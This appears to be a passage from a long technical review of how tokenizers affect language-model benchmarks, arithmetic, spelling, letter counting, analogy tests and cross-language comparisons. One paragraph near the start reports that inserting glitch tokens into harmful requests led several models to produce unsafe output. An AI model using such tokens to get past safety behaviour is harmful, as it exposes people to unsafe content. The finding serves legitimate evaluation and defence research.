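Ordinary benchmarks contain far fewer glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), plus the 164 tasks in HumanEval. Even under the wide definition, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, averaged over the ten models. The share was lowest for GSM8K (0.6%) and highest for HumanEval (7.6%), probably because code contains more unusual strings.

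The repair applied to 489 cases. Five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong, raising accuracy on these cases from 66.1% to 66.7%. Even if glitch tokens had caused every wrong answer among the 489, they would have lowered overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

This is the only direct measurement in these studies, and it covers four mostly English benchmarks. Tests in other languages may be affected more, since Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens in non-English text. But no one seems to have documented glitch tokens changing the ranking on a major benchmark.

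The effect may be larger when testers insert such tokens deliberately. Tang and colleagues added glitch tokens to harmful requests and gave 1,000 of these to each of three models. On average, the models produced unsafe output for 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The test did not include the same requests without glitch tokens, so it does not show how much the tokens raised the rate.

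### Screening a test set

For an open model, an evaluator can find the under-trained tokens with Land and Bartolo's published software, then search the test set for their IDs. The search has to cover the prompt as the model receives it, including the answer options, worked examples and chat template. Checking words separately can miss tokens that include neighboring characters. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token only with its leading space, and "$PostalCodesNL" only with its dollar sign.

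The evaluator can then rerun each affected question with the same text split into ordinary tokens. A changed answer suggests that the glitch token affected the result, but any new split can change a borderline answer, as probably happened in the two cases that GlitchPatch made worse.

Evaluators can test a closed model for glitch tokens only through its text inputs and outputs. Land and Bartolo put suspicious strings into a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked the model to reformat the list without changing the strings. Models often drop a leading space or make similar small changes even to normal words, and this prompt produced fewer of these false alarms than other prompts did. If a model cannot copy a string from a test question, the evaluator can remove that question for every model and report the scores with and without it.

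## Do errors in spelling, counting and arithmetic come from the tokenizer?

The way a tokenizer splits text explains some well-known errors. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of long additions with the default grouping of digits and 97.8% with a different grouping. The evidence on spelling and counting letters is more mixed, because models can spell most of their tokens, and some counting errors follow patterns that tokenization does not predict.

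### Digit grouping in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-3's tokenizer had no fixed rule for numbers, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups digits in threes from the left, as GPT-4o's does. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how this affected the addition of numbers with seven to nine digits. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, not token IDs, so they added commas to make the tokenizer group the digits from the right. One of their examples looks like this under the two groupings, with the comma tokens left out:

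`830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36`

`8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536`

In the second line, each group in the answer covers the same decimal places as the input groups above it. In the first line, the answer has one more digit than the inputs, so its groups do not line up with the input groups. The token 118 ends at the hundred thousands place, while 830 and 352 end at the ten thousands place.

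With eight worked examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The gain was similar with unusual separators such as "#" and "$", which suggests that commas don't help only because they are common in training text. The extra steps of computation that come with added tokens do not seem to explain the gain either, because extra spaces and separators that kept the grouping from the left also added tokens but did not produce it.

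GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the answer was as long as one of the inputs, but its accuracy with the default grouping fell to 8.25% when the answer was longer than both. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit begins the answer's second token, but it depends on digits at the end of the first token in the longer input, or in both inputs if they are the same length. The number of carries made no clear difference. The misaligned groups are a more likely cause of the errors than an inability to carry, which an evaluator might infer from the score alone.

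When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less.

The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. These are old models, but Zheng and colleagues later found that regrouping digits improved Llama 3.1's performance, which shows that the problem was not unique to OpenAI's models.

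### How output tokens change what a model has to learn

Singh and Strouse changed how already trained models read and wrote numbers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the tokenizer has an earlier effect, because it determines what a model is trained to output.

A language model predicts one token per pass through the network. To answer 347 + 231, a model that writes single digits can work out the 5, the 7 and the 8 in three passes, while a model with a token for 578 has to work out all three digits in one.

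Random guessing would produce the right answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for either model, since three guesses among ten digits give (1/10)³. But the models get different feedback if they write 579 and only the last digit is wrong. Training rewards the first model for the first two digits and corrects the third, while the second model gets no credit for the two correct digits because the whole number is one wrong token.

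Ordinary models read and write with the same tokenizer, so comparing them cannot show whether input or output tokenization matters. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two by training small models, with about 3.4 million parameters each, on three-digit addition. Some models read numbers as digits and others as whole-number tokens, and the researchers varied the answer format independently. They computed the training loss only on the answer.

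They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This puts the units digit first, so a model can calculate each digit without looking ahead. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved models for each combination.

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Accuracy (%) | Answer digits that a probe can read before the model writes any |
|---|---|---|---|
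| Digits | Digits | 100.0 | Units |
| Whole | Digits | 98.6 | Units |
| Digits | Whole | 98.9 | Units, tens and hundreds |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3 | Units, tens and hundreds |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format drives the difference in performance, and their training curves support this. In ten runs with different random starting values, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably whether they read digits or whole numbers, while models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably.

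The accuracies in the table support the conclusion less clearly. Compared with the model that used whole numbers for both input and output, changing only the input to digits raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and changing only the output raised it by 13.3. Either change was enough for the best models to reach about 99%. The output mattered more when the researchers repeated the experiment with digits in their normal order. The best models that wrote digits all scored 100%, while those that wrote whole numbers averaged about 96% with digit input and 90% with whole-number input.

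### What the models compute before they answer

The last column of the table comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Baeumel and colleagues trained a separate probe for each digit of the answer and applied it at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. In models that wrote single digits, the probes found the units digit, but their accuracy on the other two digits stayed near the 10% expected by chance. In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes found all three digits by the last layer, but they were less reliable on the units digit when the model also read whole numbers.

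This matches the researchers' prediction that a model computes what its next token requires and is not directly trained to compute more. The normal digit order tests this further, because the first digit of the answer can then depend on later ones. In 347 + 285, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but a carry from the tens makes the answer 632. To write the 6 first, a model has to work out beforehand whether the tens produce a carry.

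As expected, probes decoded the second digit more accurately in the models that wrote single digits. Accuracy rose from 11% to 29% for models that also took single digits as input, and from 12% to 69% for models that took whole numbers. For the third digit, it rose from 10% to 13% and from 18% to 56%, respectively. Models can therefore look ahead when the next digit requires it. The gap between 29% and 69% suggests that the input format affects the internal calculation even when the output format is the same.

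Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot predict how large these effects are in full-size models. Later training often rewards complete solutions, and many models write out intermediate steps. Both change what a model has to compute in one pass. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. Their evidence for large models is only indirect. Their earlier work found a separate pathway for each of three digit positions in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens.

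### Arithmetic comparisons that omit the tokenizer

Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4 have tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral split numbers into single digits. If Qwen 2.5 beats Llama 3 on an arithmetic test, part of the gap may come from this difference in tokenization.

Baeumel and colleagues checked whether researchers report how models split numbers into tokens. They collected papers from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 whose titles contained terms such as "math" or "number", and kept 120 that tested models on numerical problems. Only 11 of the papers stated how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference. Twenty tested only one kind of model, and Baeumel and colleagues could not classify the other 6 because a model's tokenizer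 was not public.

The survey relies on a keyword search and the researchers' own classification, and it does not show that tokenization changed the conclusions of those 83 papers. The effect could range from negligible to decisive, but readers cannot tell how large it was in a given paper.

### What models can spell

The popular explanation for errors such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is that a model receives tokens and never sees the letters. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model can learn how its tokens are spelled. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that splitting a word need not lose the information needed to count its letters. The number of times a letter occurs in a string is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens:

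count(letter, string) = count(letter, token₁) + … + count(letter, tokenₙ)

The split shown earlier divides "Kannapolis" into "Kann" and "apolis". Each contains one "a", so the word contains two. A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. Finding out whether real models do this requires experiments.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how well four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters spell single tokens of at least five letters. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber 6.7B spelled 58.9%. The models had different vocabularies, so these scores are not directly comparable. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy declined for later letters.

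The researchers then used probes to find where the spelling comes from. In three of the models, probes could identify the first letter from a token's embedding more than 80% of the time, but they were less accurate on later letters. Accuracy on those letters rose sharply partway through the network, about 45% of the way in Llama 3 8B. High accuracy near the last layer is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the model is about to write the letter at that point.

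Earlier studies cited by Hiraoka and Inui found that models that spell a word correctly often cannot name the letter at a given position in it. A likely reason is that a model spelling a word writes one letter at a time and can use the letters it has already written. To name the fifth letter directly, the model has to find it without writing the first four.

### Why models miscount letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word and took the most probable next token as the answer, which left no room for such intermediate steps. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, scored close to that. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers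 almost evenly.

Yet Datta and colleagues' probes could read information about the correct count from the models' early and middle layers. They also used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see how the answer changes, and found that components in the last layers lowered the score of the correct count. They conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it.

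The patching experiment included only prompts where the model already gave the correct count a higher score than the average of its two main rivals. It therefore doesn't directly explain cases where the model strongly preferred a wrong count. Still, the probe results are evidence against the idea that the model can't compute the letters.

### Spelling and counting in 2026 models

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. When the models answered without examples or written reasoning, their accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. When they reasoned first, it fell from 100% to 75%.

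This drop alone does not show that tokens cause the errors, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer. Random strings with the same lengths as the English words are a better control. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings would be harder. But the tokenizers split them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English, which should make individual letters easier to identify.

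Across all the tasks, models and prompt types, Larni and colleagues found a significant difference between English and random strings in only 25 of 197 comparisons. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25. This supports their view that large tokens make letters harder to handle, but the effect is often too small to detect.

Larger models did much better. Given four examples, three Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% on the character-counting task at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Several models were almost perfect at checking whether a word contains a letter. Written reasoning did not always help. Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes fell from 95.2% to 88.6% when it used written reasoning. The study did not test the largest commercial models, so it probably understates what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

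Different models also receive the same spelling question as different tokens. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok. The word has 28 letters, so Claude's tokens average about three letters and the others' almost six. If Claude counted the letters more accurately, its smaller tokens could be the reason.

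Some counting errors do not fit this explanation. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that every model tested counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than those in comparison lists, by 7 to 24 points, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The random strings may have been easier to count because they were more distinctive. In another test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "12" for 85% of lists with 11 items and generally tended to give even numbers. Neither token count nor word count explains that tendency.

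### The dispute over letter-string analogies

A weakness in counting can also look like a failure of reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems it had not been trained on, often as well as people. One kind uses strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m.

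Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data, so they changed the order of the alphabet. This is a counterfactual task, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes as keeping the reasoning procedure but changing the usual conditions. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on both versions of the task.

In a larger test, Lewis and Mitchell (2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*) moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet in each prompt. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked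 people's robust ability to reason by analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered another explanation, arguing that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to convert letters into positions, which requires counting. In their tests, GPT-4 scored 21.7% on its own. A version that could write and run code used it to look up each letter's position, and performed about as well as people.

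Each side tested the other's explanation in some way. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved. They argue that solving their simplest problems requires knowing only which letters are neighbors, not their numerical positions.

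Webb and colleagues tested whether running code made the difference. When they told the same system not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%, almost the same as GPT-4's score on its own. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped, but it still did worse than people. They also asked it for the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

These checks measure different abilities. GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbor but could not reliably state a distance as a number, so the counting explanation is more convincing for problems that skip a letter, which made up half of Webb and colleagues' test, than for problems that move to the next letter.

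The preprint of the reply, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted under the same title, shows where code helped. It lists the 50 errors that the system with code made on 120 problems. On problems with neighboring letters, the system solved 37 of 40 that involved extending a sequence, moving one letter forward or back, or removing a repeated letter, but only 3 of 20 that involved sorting letters or replacing one that was out of place. About half of these 17 errors followed a different but valid rule, so not all of them show a failure to reason. On problems that extended a sequence by skipping a letter, the system got nine of ten wrong because it guessed the distance without running code.

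Webb and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that GPT-4 had memorized the published problems, since the results were nearly the same with a new alphabet.

Another result from Lewis and Mitchell is harder to explain by counting. They gave the models grids of digits with one number missing. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank could appear outside the bottom right corner, while people's accuracy did not fall. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases.

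The code experiment shows that a system may score low on shuffled alphabets even if it can reason by analogy. It does not show that GPT-4 could reason this way without the code. Webb and colleagues respond that people also turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones, while Lewis and Mitchell object that turning letters into numbers avoids what the problems were designed to test.

The tokenizer probably had little to do with these errors. Spaces separated the letters in the prompts, so nearly every letter would have had its own token, but the models still failed. Neither side varied the tokenization in its controls.

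### When an error is an artifact

GPT-3.5's low score on additions with longer answers reflects a real limit for people who type plain digits. But the model solves almost all such problems when commas change how the digits are grouped into tokens, so the score is an artifact if it is used as evidence that the model cannot add.

If an error remains when every letter or digit has its own token, the way the prompt was split is not the whole cause. Many letter-counting errors in Zheng and colleagues' test persisted this way. The tokenizer may still have caused such an error during training, for example by making the model learn to write whole numbers at once. The error is a real limit of the finished model, but an evaluator should rule out the tokenizer before attributing it to the model's size or training data.

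The result also depends on which tools the system has. The hardest task in SyntaxBench gives a model a text of 200 to 500 words and asks for the characters between two numbered positions. The best model got 6.75% right. This score measures a limit of these models without tools. It does not show how well they understand the text, or how a system that can run code would perform, since a program can do the task in one line.

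## How much of the difference between two models is due to their tokenizers?

Released models differ in training data, size and training methods as well as tokenizers, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect. The closest substitute is a set of 14 small models that researchers trained alike except for their tokenizers. Within a single language, the best and worst were 3.4 to 8.0 points apart on average, and up to 46 points apart on one benchmark. No known statistic about a tokenizer reliably predicts whether it will raise or lower a model's scores.

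### Training the same model with different tokenizers

Qwen 3 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers, but they also have different architectures and were trained on different text for different lengths of time. Comparing more model families doesn't help much, because a family usually has one tokenizer, and everything else also changes between families.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained 14 models from scratch, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. The vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to about 256,000 for Gemma 2 and XGLM. Each model has about one billion parameters outside its token embeddings and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. A token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same random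 embedding in each of those models.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran these models on standard benchmarks in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. The best and worst models' scores, averaged over the five languages, differed by 4.5 points. On a test of analogies, scores ranged from 36% to 82%. The researchers also examined 45 English-only models with 350 million parameters, whose average scores differed by up to 5.0 points. Among 100 models of similar or smaller size that they trained themselves in five languages, the gap was 1.7 to 3.8 points.

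These figures are gaps between the best and worst tokenizers in a set, so two tokenizers picked at random would usually differ by less. If two released models are 20 points apart on a broad average, their tokenizers are unlikely to be the main reason, but a two-point gap could easily come from them. This rough estimate rests on models of about one billion parameters or fewer, many of which scored near chance on the harder tests. Nobody has run the experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

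Even these 14 models differ in two other ways, both caused by the tokenizer. They were trained on equal numbers of tokens but unequal amounts of text, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. A larger vocabulary also needs a larger embedding table, so the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total. A developer with a fixed token budget can reasonably count both differences as effects of the tokenizer, but a researcher studying how well a particular way of splitting suits the text should not.

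Vocabulary size explains only part of the gap. Models with larger vocabularies tended to have higher average scores, but after correction for multiple tests the relationship was significant only in Italian. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 models all have vocabularies of about 250,000 tokens, yet they are spread across the ranking.

### Misspelled and restyled questions

Altıntaş and colleagues also built a test of inputs that tokenizers are likely to split badly. They started with 40 easy questions, such as the capital of Japan, which native speakers translated and then altered in ways that real users might. They added typos, dropped or added accents, typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, and wrote Chinese in Latin letters. With extra questions in mathematics and science, the test has 4,941 items. The researchers measured the relative loss:

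loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

A fall from 80% to 60% is thus a loss of 25%. The table gives the losses for several kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | Average loss (%) | Smallest loss (%) | Largest loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative Unicode characters, English | 53 | 11 (XGLM) | 61 (Comma, mBERT) |
| Optional accents, Farsi and Chinese | 44 | 33 (TokenMonster) | 55 (Llama 3.2) |
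| Different keyboard or script, non-English | 31 | 23 (TokenMonster) | 36 (Qwen 3) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation, English | 28 | 10 (TokenMonster) | 43 (Tekken) |
| LaTeX formatting, English | 22 | 14 (mBERT) | 29 (XGLM) |
| Typos and other noise, non-English | 21 | 18 (three models) | 25 (Gemma 2, Aya) |
| Typos and other noise, English | 15 | 10 (TokenMonster) | 19 (Aya) |
| All categories | 24 | 17 (TokenMonster) | 27 (Tekken) |

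Small changes in notation could have large effects. All 14 models recognized "m^3" as a unit of volume, but only eight did when the researchers put it between the dollar signs that mark a formula in LaTeX, and only two did when they also put braces around the 3.

XGLM's tokenizer explains the model's result on decorative characters. It converts them to ordinary letters before splitting the text, so the model receives almost the same tokens as for the original question. This conversion also means that the model cannot distinguish a superscript 2 from a plain 2, or choose which one to write.

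TokenMonster is a more surprising exception, since it has only 32,000 tokens, learned from English text alone. The researchers suspect that it does well because, unlike most tokenizers, it encodes a word nearly the same way regardless of capitals and spaces. But TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76% compared with 88% for Qwen 3's. Multiplying each accuracy by the share of it that the model retained gives about 63% for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen 3. This calculation is rough because the two averages weight the categories differently, but it suggests that TokenMonster's smaller relative loss did not result in more correct answers.

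The average loss of 24% includes effects other than tokenization, because the alterations change the text as well as how it is split, and some would confuse any reader. Replacing "week" with "weak" made six of the 14 models fail a question about the number of days in a week, although both words are single tokens. ByT5, which has no learned tokens, lost 22% overall. The choice of questions also inflates the losses. The researchers kept the ones that most of their models already answered correctly, and almost any rewording would lower such a score. Only the differences between models can be attributed to the tokenizers, and 13 of the 14 models lost between 22% and 27% overall.

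Unequal amounts of training text do not seem to explain these differences. When the researchers trained four models on equal amounts of text instead of equal numbers of tokens, the pattern of losses was similar.

The researchers also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The overall loss was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size for this kind of robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because the improvement at seven billion parameters is almost as large as the spread among those 13 tokenizers.

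### Giving one model different splits

Zheng and colleagues changed only how the input text was split into tokens. Besides the random splits described earlier, they tried giving each character its own token. With this character-level split, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct kept an average of 90.8% of its normal performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B Instruct kept 62.0%.

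The size of the drop varied widely between benchmarks. Qwen's score did not change on DROP but fell by 26.6 points on Winograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. OLMo lost 49 points on the easy science questions of ARC. All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote short answers than when they chose from a list. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer can soon rely on its own text, which is split into tokens normally.

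Llama's accuracy rose on some tasks, from 49.7% to 57.4% at inventing phrases for a given acronym and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Together with the gains in arithmetic and letter counting reported earlier, these results show that a model does not always perform best with the tokenization it was trained on.

Base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, reacted very differently, writing garbled words such as "haviin" and "hoome" when given text split into characters. Yet when asked to repeat an unusually split word, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B both succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling, with accuracies of 48.2% and 55.8% where guessing would give 50%.

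Both versions probably understand the word but take the split for a typo. A base model continues the text in the same style, typos included, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes. Further training experiments support this. When the researchers trained a small model to follow instructions without the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, common English words made up 7% of its output, compared with 79% when they kept the markers. An evaluator who tests unusual splits only on a base model could therefore see its poor writing and wrongly conclude that it doesn't understand the input.

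Like the arithmetic and letter-counting tests, these experiments measure how much a trained model depends on the way its tokenizer usually splits text, not how well it would perform if it had been trained with another tokenizer.

### Do split words cause errors?

Another approach is to look at a single model's errors and check whether the questions it gets wrong contain more split words. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, did this for four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. They gave every word a penalty, which is zero if the word is a single token. Their most successful formula for the others was:

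penalty = weight × average over the word's tokens of (1 − P(token | preceding text))

The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. The researchers then tested whether wrongly answered questions had higher penalties than correctly answered ones. When they scored each question by its worst word, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 17 of 28 model-dataset combinations, where chance alone would produce one or two.

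Word rarity could explain much of this, because split words are usually rare and models answer questions about rare things less accurately. In one of the paper's examples, all four models gave the right country for Helsinki but the wrong one for Raysko Praskalo, an obscure waterfall in Bulgaria that would be hard to place with any tokenizer. All four split the waterfall's name, but two also split "Helsinki", into three and four tokens, and still answered correctly.

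The formula makes the problem worse because it includes the model's own token probabilities. If a name was rare in a model's training data, the model assigns its tokens low probability, so the penalty partly measures how familiar the model is with the word. Length matters too, since the number of tokens in the question, regardless of split words, gave a significant result in 12 of the 28 combinations. These included all four models on GSM8K, where longer problems tend to be harder.

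None of the four models showed this pattern on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3 8B showed the opposite pattern on both RTE and the geography questions, with fewer split words in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

A real effect of tokenization explains one result better than word rarity does. When only the three worst words in each question were used, the difference was significant on six datasets for Phi 3.5 mini and five for Mistral 7B, which have the smallest vocabularies, but on only four for Qwen 2.5 7B and two for Llama 3 8B. Tokenizers with smaller vocabularies split more words, while a rare word is rare for every model. However, four models are too few to separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of their other differences, and Phi is also the smallest model.

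Pawar and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors. Showing more than a correlation would require splitting the same word differently, as Zheng and colleagues did, or comparing equally common words on either side of the vocabulary cutoff, as Lesci and colleagues did for word probabilities. Replacing a split word with an unsplit synonym is not enough, because it also changes the wording. In Pawar and colleagues' example, Phi's answer became correct when "bury" was replaced with "hide" in a sentence about ostriches, but "ostriches" was still split into four pieces.

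### Can statistics about a tokenizer predict a model's score?

Training a model for every candidate tokenizer takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed many statistics that they can calculate from a tokenizer and a sample of text. The best known is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Rényi efficiency measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, and MorphScore measures how well its splits match the boundaries between meaningful parts of words.

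Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 such statistics with the scores of all 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. Nineteen were significantly correlated with performance. The strongest correlation, for the number of vocabulary tokens that begin with a space, was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. After they controlled for model size, no statistic explained more than another 1.5%, and no pair explained more than 9% in total.

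The correlation between a tokenizer statistic and test scores could even change sign. One statistic measures how steeply token frequencies fall from the most common tokens to the rarest. Among the 14 models with existing tokenizers, its correlation with scores on a grammar test was −0.48 in English and 0.26 in Italian. Among the researchers' own English models, the correlation was 0.07.

Results from a single set of models can be misleading. In the same group of 14, the researchers' new statistic, which measures whether tokens are natural units of the language, had a correlation of −0.85 with average English performance. This was the strongest correlation of any statistic, although they had expected a positive one. A study limited to this group would have reported an excellent predictor, but in the researchers' own models the statistic had no consistent relationship with performance.

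*TokEval* found stronger relationships under narrower conditions. It tested 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizer configurations, nearly all with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Higher Rényi efficiency was strongly associated with lower (better) bits per byte on the languages in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But Rényi efficiency did not significantly predict accuracy on tests of grammar or programming, so the bits-per-byte result does not conflict with the larger study, which mainly measured accuracy.

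One of the significant correlations is almost certainly due to a confound. Tokenizers that grouped digits neatly into thousands produced models with lower scores on BLiMP, an English grammar test, but there is no obvious reason why digit grouping should affect grammar. Five tokenizers were built with Unigram, an alternative to byte-pair encoding that starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. All five had the same middling score for digit grouping, and their models had some of the best grammar scores, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between algorithms.

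Predictions of a new tokenizer's performance were useful only for ruling out bad candidates. A formula fitted to 39 tokenizers predicted that Llama 3's would give the best bits per byte, but the model trained with it ranked 21st. Many of the differences between good tokenizers are also too small to measure with one training run. Retraining the same configuration with different random starting values changed the results by about 0.001 bits per byte, more than most of the gaps between neighboring tokenizers at the top of the ranking.

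### Why large effects disappear from the averages

A tokenizer can change the answer to a particular question without changing summary statistics based on token counts, because those statistics don't measure where the token boundaries fall. The digit grouping in Llama 3.1 is the clearest case. Grouping digits from the right instead of the left raised accuracy on long additions and subtractions by about 34 points, but it left the number of tokens unchanged, and therefore fertility and compression too.

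Averaging over a benchmark dilutes such effects. Because of how XGLM's tokenizer treats decorative characters, its model lost roughly 35 fewer points of accuracy on that kind of text than a model with the average tokenizer. If one question in a hundred contained such characters, this advantage would add about a third of a point to the total score. A weakness elsewhere could also offset it, since XGLM's model had the largest loss of all on LaTeX. The average would therefore be a poor guide to which tokenizer is better for a user who works mainly with formulas or styled text.

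### Further confounds in comparisons between languages

The apparent effect of a tokenizer can reverse depending on which languages are tested. In *TokEval*, tokenizers that split words into more pieces gave worse bits per byte on the 31 languages in the training data. Over all 215 languages tested, most of which the models had never seen, the same tokenizers tended to give better results. The proposed explanation is that a narrow vocabulary breaks an unfamiliar language into single bytes, and the model then makes cautious predictions. A broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words in known languages, so the model makes confident predictions that are often wrong, which leads to a higher loss.

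Researchers have also disagreed about whether models do worse in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, which build long words from many parts. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) re-examined a study by Arnett and Bergen of three possible explanations: badly placed splits, inefficient use of the vocabulary, and too little training data. Arnett and Bergen tested each explanation on a different group of languages, and only three languages were in all three groups. They concluded that the amount of data was responsible, because the gap shrank when every language had a fair amount of text. But the tokenizers, vocabulary size and languages had also changed, so any of them could have caused the improvement.

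MorphScore is also a flawed measure, because it checks only the boundary between a word's stem and its endings and ignores unnecessary splits. It therefore gives "gathered" a perfect score of 1 whether the word is split into eight letters or into "gather" and "ed". A standard measure that also counts unnecessary splits gives the eight letters 0.25.

Comparing perplexity between languages is unreliable even when the texts are translations of each other. Poelman and colleagues illustrate this with a Spanish question that could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess?" or "Can you play chess?" If the perplexity were 20 for the Spanish sentence and 22 and 18 for the English ones, the choice of translation would determine which model looks better. Converting to bits per character or per byte does not solve this, because it allows comparison across tokenizers only when the models predict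 the same text.

As an alternative, Poelman and colleagues suggest counting how many different tokens can follow each token within a word. In a collection of European Parliament proceedings, the average was 7.1 for Finnish and 2.1 for English, and the three agglutinative languages had the highest values of the 21 languages, apart from a near tie with Lithuanian. They propose that more options make the next token harder to predict, but they did not test this against model performance. By a related measure in *TokEval*, however, tokenizers for the same language gave slightly better bits per byte when their next tokens were less predictable. This result does not test the proposal, because the two measures differ in detail and a difference between languages need not hold between tokenizers for one language.

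## How do split words distort probes of a model's internal states?

When a tokenizer splits a word, a probe can miss what the model represents about it, either because the researcher probes the wrong token or because the probe reads a layer before the model has combined the pieces. In the models tested so far, the last token of a split word comes to represent most of the word's identity within the first one to ten layers. A probe can also score well just by recognizing particular tokens. On number comparisons, probes of an untrained model reached 86% to 89% accuracy.

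### Choosing which token to read

To train a probe, a researcher runs many texts through a finished model, saves the activation at one layer and one token position for each text, and fits a small classifier that predicts a label from it. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, a linear probe computes:

P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are numbers learned from labeled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the researcher concludes that this layer contains the property in an easily readable form.

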